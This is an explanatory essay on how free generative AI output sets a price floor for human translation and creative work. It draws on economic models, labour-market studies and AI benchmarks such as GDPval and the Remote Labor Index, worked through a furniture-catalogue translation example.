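# Free AI output and the price of mediocre human work

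## What does it mean to say that free AI output sets a quality floor?

Generative AI is software that produces text, translations, pictures or computer code on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone with a browser has been able to use such software, at almost no cost for a small job. It produces the same kinds of work that translators, copywriters and illustrators sell for a living. The *quality floor* is the quality a buyer can get from AI at almost no cost. According to the quality floor claim, people can hardly sell work below that level any more. The effect on work above the floor is disputed. AI may end paid work for only the weakest members of a profession, or it may change demand and pay across the whole profession.

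Suppose a six-person firm that makes garden furniture wants its product page in German. A few years ago, it could pay a translator, ask the colleague who did German at school, or go without. If it hired a mediocre translator, whose text was correct enough but a little stiff, it was paying for the whole difference between having no German page and having a usable one. Now someone in the office can paste the page into a chatbot and get a usable, slightly stiff translation within a minute. The mediocre translator's work is no worse than before, but the firm will now pay only for what the translator adds to the free text, which may be nothing.

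A good translator's text may still sell more chairs than the free one, so the firm has a reason to pay for it. But the translator now offers a smaller improvement, because the firm already has a passable translation. Whether good translators' prices fall depends on how much buyers care about the remaining difference, how many other good translators compete for the work, and whether a firm where nobody reads German well can see the difference. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) includes a formal model of the floor, in which buyers choose between two creators of unequal quality and a platform's AI, and can always use general-purpose AI elsewhere instead.

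The idea of a quality floor predates chatbots. Friedman and Mandelbaum (2011), in the chapter *Average Is Over* of their book *That Used to Be Us*, argued that smart machines and talented foreign workers had become available to virtually every employer, so work that was average ten years earlier was now below average. In a 2013 book also titled *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a worker's skills complement the computer or compete with it, and expected the gains to go to whatever stayed scarce, including labour with unique skills. The strictest kind of floor appears in his chapter on freestyle chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. Farnam Street's *Average Is Over*, a summary of the book with long extracts, concludes from that chapter that adding a person below some level of skill makes the team weaker than the program alone.

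*Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?* (2013), a Brookings review, points out that Cowen expected employers to measure each worker's value very precisely. His forecast depends on that assumption, and the furniture firm does not meet it. If buyers can't tell good work from average work, being good is worth much less.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose we group translators into *tiers* by the quality of their work. Free AI output could affect these tiers in at least four ways, each with different observable effects.

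| Outcome | Number of jobs | Prices | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-tier elimination | Collapses at the bottom, holds above | Hold for those who remain | Near zero at the bottom, steady at the top |
| Pay compression | Holds, or grows if weaker workers can enter | Top prices move towards bottom prices | The top loses the largest percentage |
| Fall in price at every tier | Could go either way, with no tier singled out | Fall by a similar percentage everywhere | Fall everywhere unless extra orders make up for it; ratios between tiers hold |
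| Loss of the middle, gains at the top | Shrinks in the middle, holds or grows at the top | Fall in the middle, rise at the top | Down sharply in the middle, up at the top |

Most people mean *lower-tier elimination* when they talk about a floor. In *Did we give up before AI arrived?* (Seth's Blog, 2024), the marketing writer Seth Godin says that AI can often write, draw or compose as well as a mediocre freelancer, and that the raised bar is a challenge to exceed the minimum. When the cheapest translators leave, the average price rises and the spread of prices among the remaining translators narrows, even though no one's pay has changed. Anyone who looks only at active translators could mistake this for pay compression. Researchers can avoid the mistake by following the same people over time and counting those who have stopped as earning nothing.

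*Pay compression* is a narrowing of the differences in price or earnings between weak and strong workers. On the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argued for something like it, against what Smith called the "Average Is Over" consensus. Smith's argument is that older software rewarded people who could think like a machine, whereas generative AI does much of that thinking for them, as a steam shovel does the digging, so natural ability becomes less scarce and less valuable. Cowen, too, now expects some losses near the top. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported a speech in which Cowen named Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners as people who might lose. But Cowen's comparison is between groups in the economy and is partly about status, so it does not show how the best lawyers will fare against middling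 ones.

A *fall in price at every tier* would happen if clients cut every quote by the same percentage, for instance because they assumed that a first draft now takes everyone less time. This is easy to confuse with pay compression because both narrow the dollar gap between good and mediocre work, but only compression narrows the percentage gap. Say a good translator charges $200 a page and a mediocre one $100. If the prices drop to $140 and $70, both have lost 30% and the good translator still earns twice as much per page. If they drop to $120 and $90, which is pay compression, the good translator earns only a third more.

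The remaining possibility is a *loss of the middle with gains at the top*. Penguin Random House's *Average is Over* page, the publisher's summary of Cowen's book, describes an economy with growth only at the top and the bottom. Godin's later view, in *The smush* (Seth's Blog, July 2026), is close to this and harsher than the 2024 post. Godin writes that new creative tools make the best work a little worse and bad work a lot better. Remarkable work may then do better than ever, while the market for pretty-good and even very good human work suffers. Godin adds that less genius will emerge when less good work is made, which would eventually weaken the top as well. The investor and essayist Paul Graham also expects the middle to disappear, but for another reason. Graham (2024) argues in *Writes and Write-Nots* that people who no longer have to write will never learn to do it tolerably, which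 is a prediction about who can write and only indirectly about who gets paid.

None of these writers offers earnings data by tier, but older evidence from computerization suggests that the number of jobs and the level of pay can move in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares how US occupations changed between 1980 and 2018 as they lost tasks. Computers took over mostly the easier tasks of accounting clerks, which left the problem-solving. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi driving, where satellite navigation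 made knowledge of the streets worthless, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

So the direction depends on which part of the job the machine does. Producing a passable draft may be the easy part of a contract translator's work, but it was the whole expertise of someone who sold passable drafts. These figures compare whole occupations, not tiers within one, and Autor and Thompson assume that people in the occupation must still do the tasks the machine doesn't. The furniture firm doesn't need anyone to do those tasks and can use the free page as it is.

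### Substitution and assistance

*Substitution* means the buyer uses AI instead of hiring a person, while *assistance* means the hired person uses AI to do the work. Both can involve the same program. The furniture firm substitutes when it pastes its page into a chatbot, but a translator who pastes in the same page and then improves the result is using AI as assistance. *Post-editing*, in which a translator corrects a machine's version, usually at a lower rate, combines elements of both.

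The distinction matters because the two can favour opposite ends of a profession. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones. They then add AI of different kinds:

- AI that can only advise does not compete for the routine work, and it helps with the hard problems. The least knowledgeable people gain the most.
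- AI that works alone at the level of the routine workers competes with them and gives the experts cheap help. The least knowledgeable lose and the most knowledgeable gain.
- AI that works alone at the level of the experts benefits both ends. People who had only just qualified as problem-solvers go back to routine work, which looks a good deal like a loss of the middle.

In this model, a rule that confines AI to advice protects the weakest workers but lowers total output. The model is about how firms organize work, so it doesn't obviously apply to a customer who skips the firm and asks a chatbot.

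Freelancers face the same choice. Seth Godin's *Freelancer as centaur* (Seth's Blog, 2025) gives them two good options. They can do better work by hand than the AI does, which Godin expects to get harder, or they can be very good at having AI work for them.

*Output compression* is a narrowing of differences in the quality or speed of work between weak and strong workers. Several early experiments found it, and Smith infers pay compression from it on Noahpinion, but that doesn't reliably follow. Suppose a weak translator's pages score 50 out of 100 and a strong one's score 90, and with a chatbot's help they score 75 and 92. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 17. But if the client can use a chatbot alone to get a translation that scores 70 for free, the weak translator adds only 5 points and the strong one adds 22. If clients pay for each point added beyond what they can get for free, the strong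 translator's work was worth less than twice as much as the weak one's before chatbots, and is now worth more than four times as much.

Pay gaps can also narrow while gaps in the quality of work stay the same. If clients can no longer tell who is better, they will choose by price. This is *commoditization*, in which buyers come to treat workers as interchangeable and give skill less weight relative to price.

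A reader replied to Smith that the experiments resemble a contrived game with low stakes, and that in real markets the tools would multiply skill instead of adding to it. Adding 20 points to everyone's work would narrow the relative gap between weak and strong workers, while adding 20% would widen the gap in points. Smith's reading fits the early experiments better, but those experiments measured output, while the reader's claim was about markets.

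### AI exposure and difference-in-differences

Researchers can rarely observe a client replacing a translator with a chatbot, so they mostly compare kinds of work that AI can do with kinds that it can't. They do this using a measure of *AI exposure*, an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up greatly. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) starts from a common scale. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could double its speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes. A translator who spends half the week translating (1), a fifth of it preparing files and term lists (0.5) and the rest dealing with clients (0) has an exposure of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, or 60%.

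Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, then measures how much of this work people actually use AI for. A task counts only if people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. The same translator's observed exposure is 25% if people use Claude only to help with translating and not for file preparation. It rises to 50% if the translating is fully automatic. The gap between possible and observed use was wide in March 2026. In computing and mathematical occupations, possible use covered 94% of tasks, while observed use covered 33%.

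Translators and writers come near the top of rankings of AI exposure, including one by Microsoft researchers that Fortune reported, but a high rank is not a forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five measures to sort 831 occupations into four groups. It warns that the groups don't predict employment or wages, and don't distinguish between AI automating work and AI helping workers. Most of the measures also leave out image generation, which makes them a poor guide for illustrators. And because each score covers a whole occupation, the best and worst translators get the same one, so exposure alone can't distinguish lower-tier elimination from pay compression.

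Many studies estimate the effect of exposure to AI with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one over the same period. Say translation jobs on a freelance website fall from 1,000 a month to 800 after ChatGPT's release, while jobs for wedding photographers, whom AI affects little, fall from 1,000 to 950. Translation lost 200 jobs and photography lost 50, so the estimated effect is 150 jobs. The method assumes that without AI, jobs in the two trades would have changed by the same amount. That is a stronger assumption when the groups already differ a lot; in Anthropic's data, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than the unexposed ones even before ChatGPT. The method also fails if translators who run out of work take up photography and push down earnings there, because AI then hurts the comparison group too and the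 estimate is too small.

Comparing tiers takes even more care. Quality can't be observed directly, so studies rank workers by a stand-in such as past earnings, client ratings or hourly rate. Some of last year's top earners had a lucky year and some of the lowest earners had an unlucky one, so the gap between the groups would tend to narrow even without AI. Suppose the translators who earned most last year lose 20% of their earnings this year and those who earned least lose 12%, while the top-earning photographers lose 15% and the lowest-earning ones gain 4%. Subtracting the photographers' changes from the translators' gives an estimated AI effect of a 5-percentage-point loss for the top translators and a 16-point loss for the bottom ones, even though the top translators' earnings fell more.

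## What should a free substitute do to the price of better and worse human work?

Suppose the furniture firm now wants its whole catalogue in German, quality runs from 0 to 100, and each point of quality is worth v dollars to the firm. With no AI and nobody else to ask, the firm would pay up to v × q for a translation of quality q. A free chatbot that produces quality a changes this, because the firm can have the first a points for nothing. The most it will pay a translator is then

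v(q − a)

or nothing at all if the translator's work is no better than the chatbot's. The table shows this limit for three translators when a point is worth $10 and the chatbot scores 40.

| Translator | Limit without AI | Limit with free AI | Limit if the translator also uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | $300 (quality 30) | $0 (quality 30) | $200 (quality 60) |
| Middle | $500 (quality 50) | $100 (quality 50) | $250 (quality 65) |
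| Best | $800 (quality 80) | $400 (quality 80) | $420 (quality 82) |

If nobody will translate the catalogue for less than $150, free AI drives out the two lower-scoring translators. The middle translator's work is 10 points better than the chatbot's, but those 10 points are worth only $100. To be worth $150, a translator has to beat the chatbot by at least 15 points.

The best translator stays, but the firm's limit falls by $400 for everyone above the floor, a cut of 50% for the best translator and 80% for the middle one. The firm would once have paid the best translator 1.6 times as much as the middle one, and now it would pay four times as much. So the floor lowers the limit for every tier while widening the relative gap among those above it. The lower limit makes this harsher on the top than lower-tier elimination, and the wider gap makes it the reverse of pay compression. With a better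 chatbot, the best translator leaves too, because the limit for their work falls to $200 at a = 60 and $100 at a = 70.

If the translators use AI themselves, their scores might rise to 60, 65 and 82, narrowing the gaps in the quality of their output, as several early experiments found. All three would then clear the $150 minimum, and the best translator's limit would be about 1.7 times the middle one's, close to what it was before AI. But this result depends on how far a translator with a chatbot beats a chatbot alone. If AI raised the weakest translator only to 45, their limit would be $50, which is below the minimum, so they would earn nothing from a 15-point improvement.

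Assistance also saves time, which a price per job doesn't show. Suppose the catalogue used to take the best translator eight hours and now takes four. At the limit, their hourly earnings rise from $100 before AI to $105 now, although the price of the job almost halves. They earn more in total only if they can find enough clients to fill the other four hours.

### Competition between translators

Few translators can charge the limit, because the client can hire someone else. Before AI, the middle translator would do the catalogue for $150, which left the firm $350 better off than having no German catalogue. The best translator had to offer at least as good a deal, so could charge no more than $450. A free chatbot replaces the middle translator as the firm's best alternative, but it leaves the firm $400 better off, only $50 more than before. The most the best translator can charge therefore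 falls from $450 to $400, a drop of 11% rather than 50%.

The middle translator does much worse. When the best translator was busy, only the weakest could undercut the middle one, who could charge up to $350. Now the middle translator can't get $150. So with competition, the outcome looks a lot more like lower-tier elimination.

When translators use AI, the cheaper, middle translator can compete again. At quality 65 and a price of $150, the middle translator leaves the firm $500 better off, which is more than the free chatbot does. The best translator can then charge only $320. That is 20% less than before, even though AI has made their work slightly better, because it has improved the middle translator's work more.

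Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, worked out this logic for firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose their quality, and then set a price. Buyers in the model have the same tastes but different incomes, and production costs nothing. Two sellers of different quality both make money, and both make more when the better one improves, because a wider gap lets each charge more. When the qualities are fairly close, the weaker seller's revenue is proportional to (u₂ − u₁)/u₁ and the better one's to (u₂ − u₁)/u₂, where u₁ is the lower quality and u₂ the higher. If the sellers improve from 50 and 80 to 65 and 82, the weaker one's revenue falls by 56% and the better one's by 45%. Output compression can therefore hurt both weak and strong workers, even when all of them produce better work.

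With three or more sellers, at least two of them choose the highest quality possible and compete the price down to zero. Displaced workers could start similar competition in a real profession. Suppose the middle translator loses their clients, spends a year specializing in furniture and safety standards, and comes back with a score of 78, still willing to work for $150. The best translator, who scores 80 without AI, can now charge only $170. The free chatbot lowered the best translator's price by $50, and the newcomer has lowered it by another $230.

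At $170, however, the firm gains $630 from hiring the best translator and only $400 from using the chatbot, so it hires the translator. Shaked and Sutton describe an extreme version of this, in which competition among good products makes them so cheap that even the poorest buyer doesn't want the bad one for free. More competition among the best workers would preserve some human work but lower its pay.

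### Clients who care more about quality, and clients who care less

The value of $10 a point is one client's. A drug company translating dosage instructions might put it at $25, and a café translating its menu at $1.50. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, modelled buyers who differ in this way. A buyer whose taste for quality is θ gains θq − p from a product of quality q at price p. If the seller also offers a cheaper version of quality q₁ at price p₁, the buyer will pay at most p₁ + θ(q − q₁) for the better one, since at any higher price the cheaper version is the better deal. If p₁ is zero and q₁ is the chatbot's quality, this maximum is θ(q − q₁), which is the v(q − a) of the catalogue example.

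In Mussa and Rosen's model, a monopolist sells both versions. It makes the cheap version worse than it would be under competition, or withdraws it, so that the buyers who care most about quality have less reason to switch to it and will pay more for the good one. Translators can't do this because they don't control the chatbot.

Differences between clients can also raise the best translator's price while reducing their income. Suppose the translator has no close rival, quotes every client the same price and values the time each job takes at $150. Ten clients value a point at $10 and five at $25. Without AI, the best price is $800. All fifteen clients pay it, and the translator makes $9,750 after subtracting the value of their time, compared with $9,250 from serving only the five keen clients at $2,000. Once a free chatbot scores 40, the ordinary clients will pay no more than $400 and the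 keen ones no more than $1,000. After subtracting the value of their time, the translator would now make $3,750 from fifteen jobs at $400 or $4,250 from five at $1,000. So they drop the ordinary clients and raise the price by 25%. Someone tracking only top translators' rates would see that increase but miss that this translator has lost two thirds of their jobs and more than half of their income.

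Low prices can also bring in new clients. Before AI, the café would not have hired the best translator, because it would pay at most $120 and the translator wanted $150. If AI cuts the job to a third of the time, the translator might accept $50. With a free menu of quality 40 available, the café would pay up to $63 for work of quality 82, so it hires the translator. The model can't show whether there are enough cafés like this to replace the clients who leave.

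### Superstars

Sherwin Rosen returned to differences in quality in 1981 to explain why the best performers earn so much more than the second rank when most listeners can barely hear the difference. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, his theory combines two conditions. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so several mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. The second is that one performance can serve a large audience at little extra cost.

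A commissioned translation meets only the first condition. Two extra points of quality are worth $20 to the furniture firm, and the translator has to do the extra work again on the next job. A novelist with 50,000 readers who each value a point at 10 cents gains $10,000 from the same two points. Free AI stories of quality 40 would still reduce what each reader will pay by $4, so a large audience multiplies the loss too. But a novelist whose work is slightly better than a rival's can sell to the rival's readers without writing more, whereas a busy translator has to turn clients away.

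AI assistance could weaken that constraint. In the catalogue example, the middle translator got work only when the best one was busy. If AI let the best translator finish four catalogues in the time one used to take, they would be busy less often. Commissioned work would then move some way towards Rosen's case, with more jobs going to the best translators and fewer to middling ones.

### When the floor itself moves

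The chatbot's output, which scores 40, is worth more to some clients than to others. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that cheap AI output sets a new benchmark for the price of human labour, above all for middle-tier work. It predicts less pressure on prices where errors are costly, where regulation requires a responsible human, where buyers can't easily evaluate the specialist knowledge involved, or where they care that a person did the work. Suppose the firm expects errors in an unchecked AI catalogue to cost it $300 on average, perhaps because a wrong load limit on a bench leads to claims. The free version is then worth $100 to the firm, down from $400. If human translators don't make such errors, the best one can charge up to $700 and the middle one up to $400, so both stay in business.

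Human work can also raise the floor. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, the platform trains its AI on creators' work, and the AI improves with the number of creators it trains on and the quality of their work. If training on the best translator's past work raised the chatbot's quality from 40 to 45, the firm's limit would fall by another $50 for every translator above the floor, including those whose work the platform never used. In that model, training also makes prompting easier, which matters because free AI output is worth less to a buyer who has to spend an hour prompting to get something usable.

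*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) treats AI content as a kind of pollution whose cost grows with the amount on the market. A buyer of human work gains θq − p − Φ(D), where D is the amount of AI content and Φ is the pollution cost. As AI content becomes cheaper to produce, the price of human work falls but the pollution cost rises. If that cost is high enough, society is worse off despite the lower prices. Buyers who care most about quality may lose from cheap AI even if they never use it.

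### How standardized work can raise output and lower wages

Many translators and copywriters work for agencies or companies, not directly for clients, and an employer can use technology to lower pay without replacing anyone. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, explain how this can happen. Their examples are fast food, warehouses and call centres, where employers have simplified the work until almost anyone can do it. What a worker produces in their model is

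A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

Here z is the quality of the firm's technology, ω (omega) is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. On standardized tasks, the worker's know-how makes no difference to the result. For example, a barista's skill affects a hand-made coffee but not one from a push-button machine. Someone still has to do every task, which is how Fukui and colleagues distinguish standardization from automation.

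If a firm has z = 100 and no tasks are standardized, a worker with ω = 25 produces 25 and a worker with ω = 100 produces 100. Standardizing half the tasks raises the first worker's output to 50, and standardizing three quarters raises it to 71, while the second worker's output stays at 100. When s reaches 1, both produce 100, so the poorly suited worker's output has quadrupled. This narrowing of the gap between workers is output compression.

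Wages can fall all the same. A firm with good technology now loses less by hiring somebody who doesn't suit the job, so it turns fewer applicants away and fills its vacancies faster. An empty job is therefore worth more to the firm, and no particular worker is worth paying much to attract. In the model, wages satisfy

(A − R − w)/w = 1/ε

where A is now average output per worker, w is the average wage and R is the value to the firm of having an unfilled job, expressed as a flow over time like the wage. The elasticity ε measures how much faster the firm fills a job when it offers more pay. Suppose ε is 2, output is worth $100 an hour and R is $10. The wage is then $60. If standardization raises output to $110 and R to $35, the wage falls to $50. In the usual theory of employers with power over wages, R doesn't appear, and the same rise in output would raise the wage.

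To get realistic magnitudes, Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to US firms around 1980 and then let firms pay to standardize more. They set the cost so that the share of employment at firms with at least 10,000 employees rose by 4.3 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2023. In the simulation, these firms raise s from 0.5 to about 0.63, their output per worker rises by more than 25%, and their wages fall by about 8%. Their pay advantage over the smallest firms drops from more than 50% to about 30%. The actual advantage fell further, from almost 60% in the 1980s to about 20% in the 2010s.

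Better technology instead raises wages if the share of standardized tasks stays the same. A higher z makes each filled job more valuable, so the firm offers more pay to fill it sooner. By this logic, a translation agency should pay its post-editors more when it gives them a better engine, but less when it lets an already good engine determine more of the wording.

The effect on wages also depends on whether all employers standardize. If firms are identical, workers keep the same share of output however standardized their jobs are. McDonald's can easily replace a worker who leaves, but the worker can just as easily get a job at Burger King. Since any translation agency can use a chatbot, generative AI may be closer to this case than to one in which a few large firms pull ahead. If so, wages would rise or fall in proportion to output.

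Kim (2026), in a conference discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”, drew attention to the paper's assumption that a job outlasts the person who does it. The paper's appendix includes a version of the model in which an unfilled job has almost no value to the firm. In that version the main results reverse, and more standardization lowers output per worker and raises labour's share. A furniture firm that wants one catalogue, for example, has no lasting job to fill. The theory therefore fits agencies with a steady flow of work better than one-off commissions, and the freelance marketplace Upwork is a hard test for it.

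Kim also noted that workers in the model don't receive training or look for better jobs while employed. The model therefore leaves out a cost to the firm, since people may be quicker to quit a standardized job. The evidence is also indirect, because Fukui and colleagues infer the rise in standardization from the growth of large firms. Kim suggested that better working conditions or closer monitoring at those firms could also explain why their pay advantage shrank. Some support comes from surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, in which firms with more than 5,000 employees spent about a third as much per hire as firms with fewer than 100. But the sample was not representative, and large firms may have other ways of hiring cheaply.

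The model can't show which tier loses most, because all its workers are equally good until they meet a particular employer. It also doesn't imply that workers are worse off overall, since standardized jobs pay less but are easier to get. Kim called the effect on welfare an open question.

### Which tasks the machine takes over

Autor and Thompson offer a different explanation for lower pay, which is that more people can do the job. Their theory assumes that people who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the other way round, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all its remaining tasks. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify for the rest, and competition between them lowers pay. If it takes over the easy tasks, the job consists mostly of hard ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do can charge more.

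This is how Autor and Thompson explain why accounting clerks became fewer and better paid after computerization, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. To test the idea on 303 US occupations, they estimated the expertise each task requires from the wording of official job descriptions. They assumed that a task described in rare words that belong to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, takes more expertise than one described in everyday words. They then compared the descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, they report that a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise went with 18% higher wages and lower employment.

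The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and their pay rose, while those that lost tasks shrank but their pay did not fall. Autor and Thompson compare a change in the number of tasks to a shift in demand for workers, and a change in expertise to a shift in supply.

Changes in translators' pay and numbers give a rough way to tell the mechanisms apart. If clients use free AI instead of hiring translators, demand falls, so pay and jobs should fall together, or at least not move in opposite directions. If AI does the expert part of work that a person must still finish, pay should fall while the number of translators grows. If AI does only the simple part, pay should rise while the number of translators falls.

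In a footnote, Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for that last pattern. Accounting clerks may have become so productive that fewer were needed to do all the accounting anyone wanted. The model excludes this by assuming that a 10% fall in the price of an occupation's output raises sales by more than 10%, which may not be true of German furniture catalogues.

The same task can be expert work for one person and a chore for another, so one tool can affect senior and junior workers in the same profession differently. In Autor and Thompson's example, senior software engineers hand routine code to AI and spend more time on design, so their pay should rise. Junior engineers mainly offered routine coding, so their pay should fall and the pay gap should widen. Meanwhile, people who know what they want to build but have little technical skill enter the field.

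In medicine, they expect the reverse. If AI diagnoses complex conditions, it takes over some of doctors' most expert work. Doctors' pay may fall, and nurse practitioners may earn more if the law lets them take on more of the work, which would compress pay. Drafting in translation could fit either case. It may be routine for a translator who specializes in patent law and is paid for getting the claims right, but it is most of the art for a literary translator.

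Autor and Thompson also warn that working with AI may be only temporary. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a program beat programs alone for a short time, until the programs improved and the person no longer helped. In the catalogue example, a translator using the chatbot would then score no higher than the chatbot alone. In that case q equals a, and the firm will pay nothing, even for the best translator.

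## How good is free AI output next to paid human work?

The chatbot's score of 40 in the catalogue example was an assumption. Real tests don't give a single number to replace it, because the same AI model can match experienced professionals on some jobs and fail at most others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the professionals on 84.9% of tasks in one test and on 6.3% of projects in another.

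The higher score comes from GDPval, a test OpenAI built from the work of people in 44 mostly digital occupations. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals wrote up tasks from their own jobs and supplied the finished work. AI models got the same requests and files. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the unlabeled results. The best of the paper's seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for a newer model, reports other tests instead of GDPval.

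The lower score comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 whole projects that freelancers from Upwork had already completed. The median project took them 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

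The research group Epoch AI tests AI models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard expected of an employee.

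| Test | Work | Judges | Human standard | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single tasks, about 7 hours on average | Professionals in the same occupation (2025 paper) | One professional's version; 14 years' experience on average | 84.9% as good or better (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects, 29 hours on average | Three trained evaluators | The version by an experienced Upwork freelancer | 15.8% as good or better (Fable 5) |
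| Epoch's own tasks | Regular work at a research group | Epoch, against a list of requirements | What Epoch expects of its staff | No model met the standard (November 2026) |

### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

The evidence is mixed on whether AI does worse on longer projects, which have more parts that can go wrong. If a job has ten parts and AI gets each one right 85% of the time, it gets the whole job right only about 20% of the time. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, and they failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person.

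The kind of output probably matters more. Remote Labor Index projects include 3D models, architecture and animation, which require an agent to operate professional software and keep a set of files consistent, whereas GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software. Of the failed projects that Scale Labs analysed, 45.6% were of amateur quality and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a file was missing or a video ended early. The early successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval. Cheap freelancers sell several of these, so free AI output could set a high minimum standard in parts of the market despite the low overall score.

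Differences in test design may widen the gap further. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the professional's, while GDPval's graders could only guess from the style. OpenAI has also published 220 of the GDPval tasks, whereas 230 of the 240 freelance projects are private, so developers could more easily prepare their models for GDPval. GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse.

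Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over a whole digital profession. This is more reassuring for employees than for freelancers, because a client like the furniture firm has to write a brief for a translator anyway and can paste the same brief into a chatbot.

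### Which professionals the AI is up against

GDPval's professionals had at least four years' experience and a record of recognition and promotion, so they were probably better than average, though not necessarily among the best in their field. The Remote Labor Index also checked the quality of its freelancers' work, and kept only 240 of 550 projects. But its average project cost $633 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour, while GDPval values its professionals' time at about $54 an hour, based on typical US wages. If higher pay reflects greater skill, GPT-5.5 did much better against the more skilled group, so weak human competition can't explain its high GDPval score.

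None of these tests compares AI with a mediocre professional. If AI matches someone with 14 years' experience on a task, it presumably does better than mediocre professionals too. But when AI fails to match a good freelancer, a weak freelancer might have failed as well, so a low score doesn't mean that mediocre work is safe from AI competition.

Free output can also set a floor without beating human work, since a buyer only needs it to be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of professionals to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They most often rated it acceptable but not as good. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second grader preferred the AI's version. GPT-5 beat experienced professionals on only 39% of tasks in 2025, so it lost on at most 61%. Together, these figures suggest that no more than about 18% of all its work was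 unfit for use and more than 80% was usable.

None of the three tests scores translation or literary prose separately. GDPval does score plain text separately from other formats, and GPT-5 did best on it of the 2025 models, though its win rate was still low. The later GDPval scores suggest that the minimum quality of short, fully specified text is now much higher, but they don't measure how a chatbot's German compares with a good translator's.

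Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that US adults recognized AI-generated images about 71% of the time for early versions of Midjourney, but only 54% of the time for models released since 2025, which is close to chance. Images that pass for human work can still be wrong for the client. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, the result contained too much information to be clear, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. Yet Fable 5.1 makes basic charts so reliably that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered keeps the average score down, so the score understates how much routine work AI can do.

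### What the buyer still pays

AI of any given quality soon becomes very cheap. Roodman and Bye estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Roodman notes in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the 13-fold figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate may differ for translation or copywriting. One reader of the Roodman and Bye article objected that prices are low partly because AI companies sell at a loss. If so, some of the fall could reverse.

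The best AI is not free, at least for large jobs. In the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. At that maximum, each successful project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the budget. But if prices for this kind of work also fell 13-fold a year, $150 would become about $12 after one year and less than $1 after two. Free AI therefore reaches the level of the best AI after a delay.

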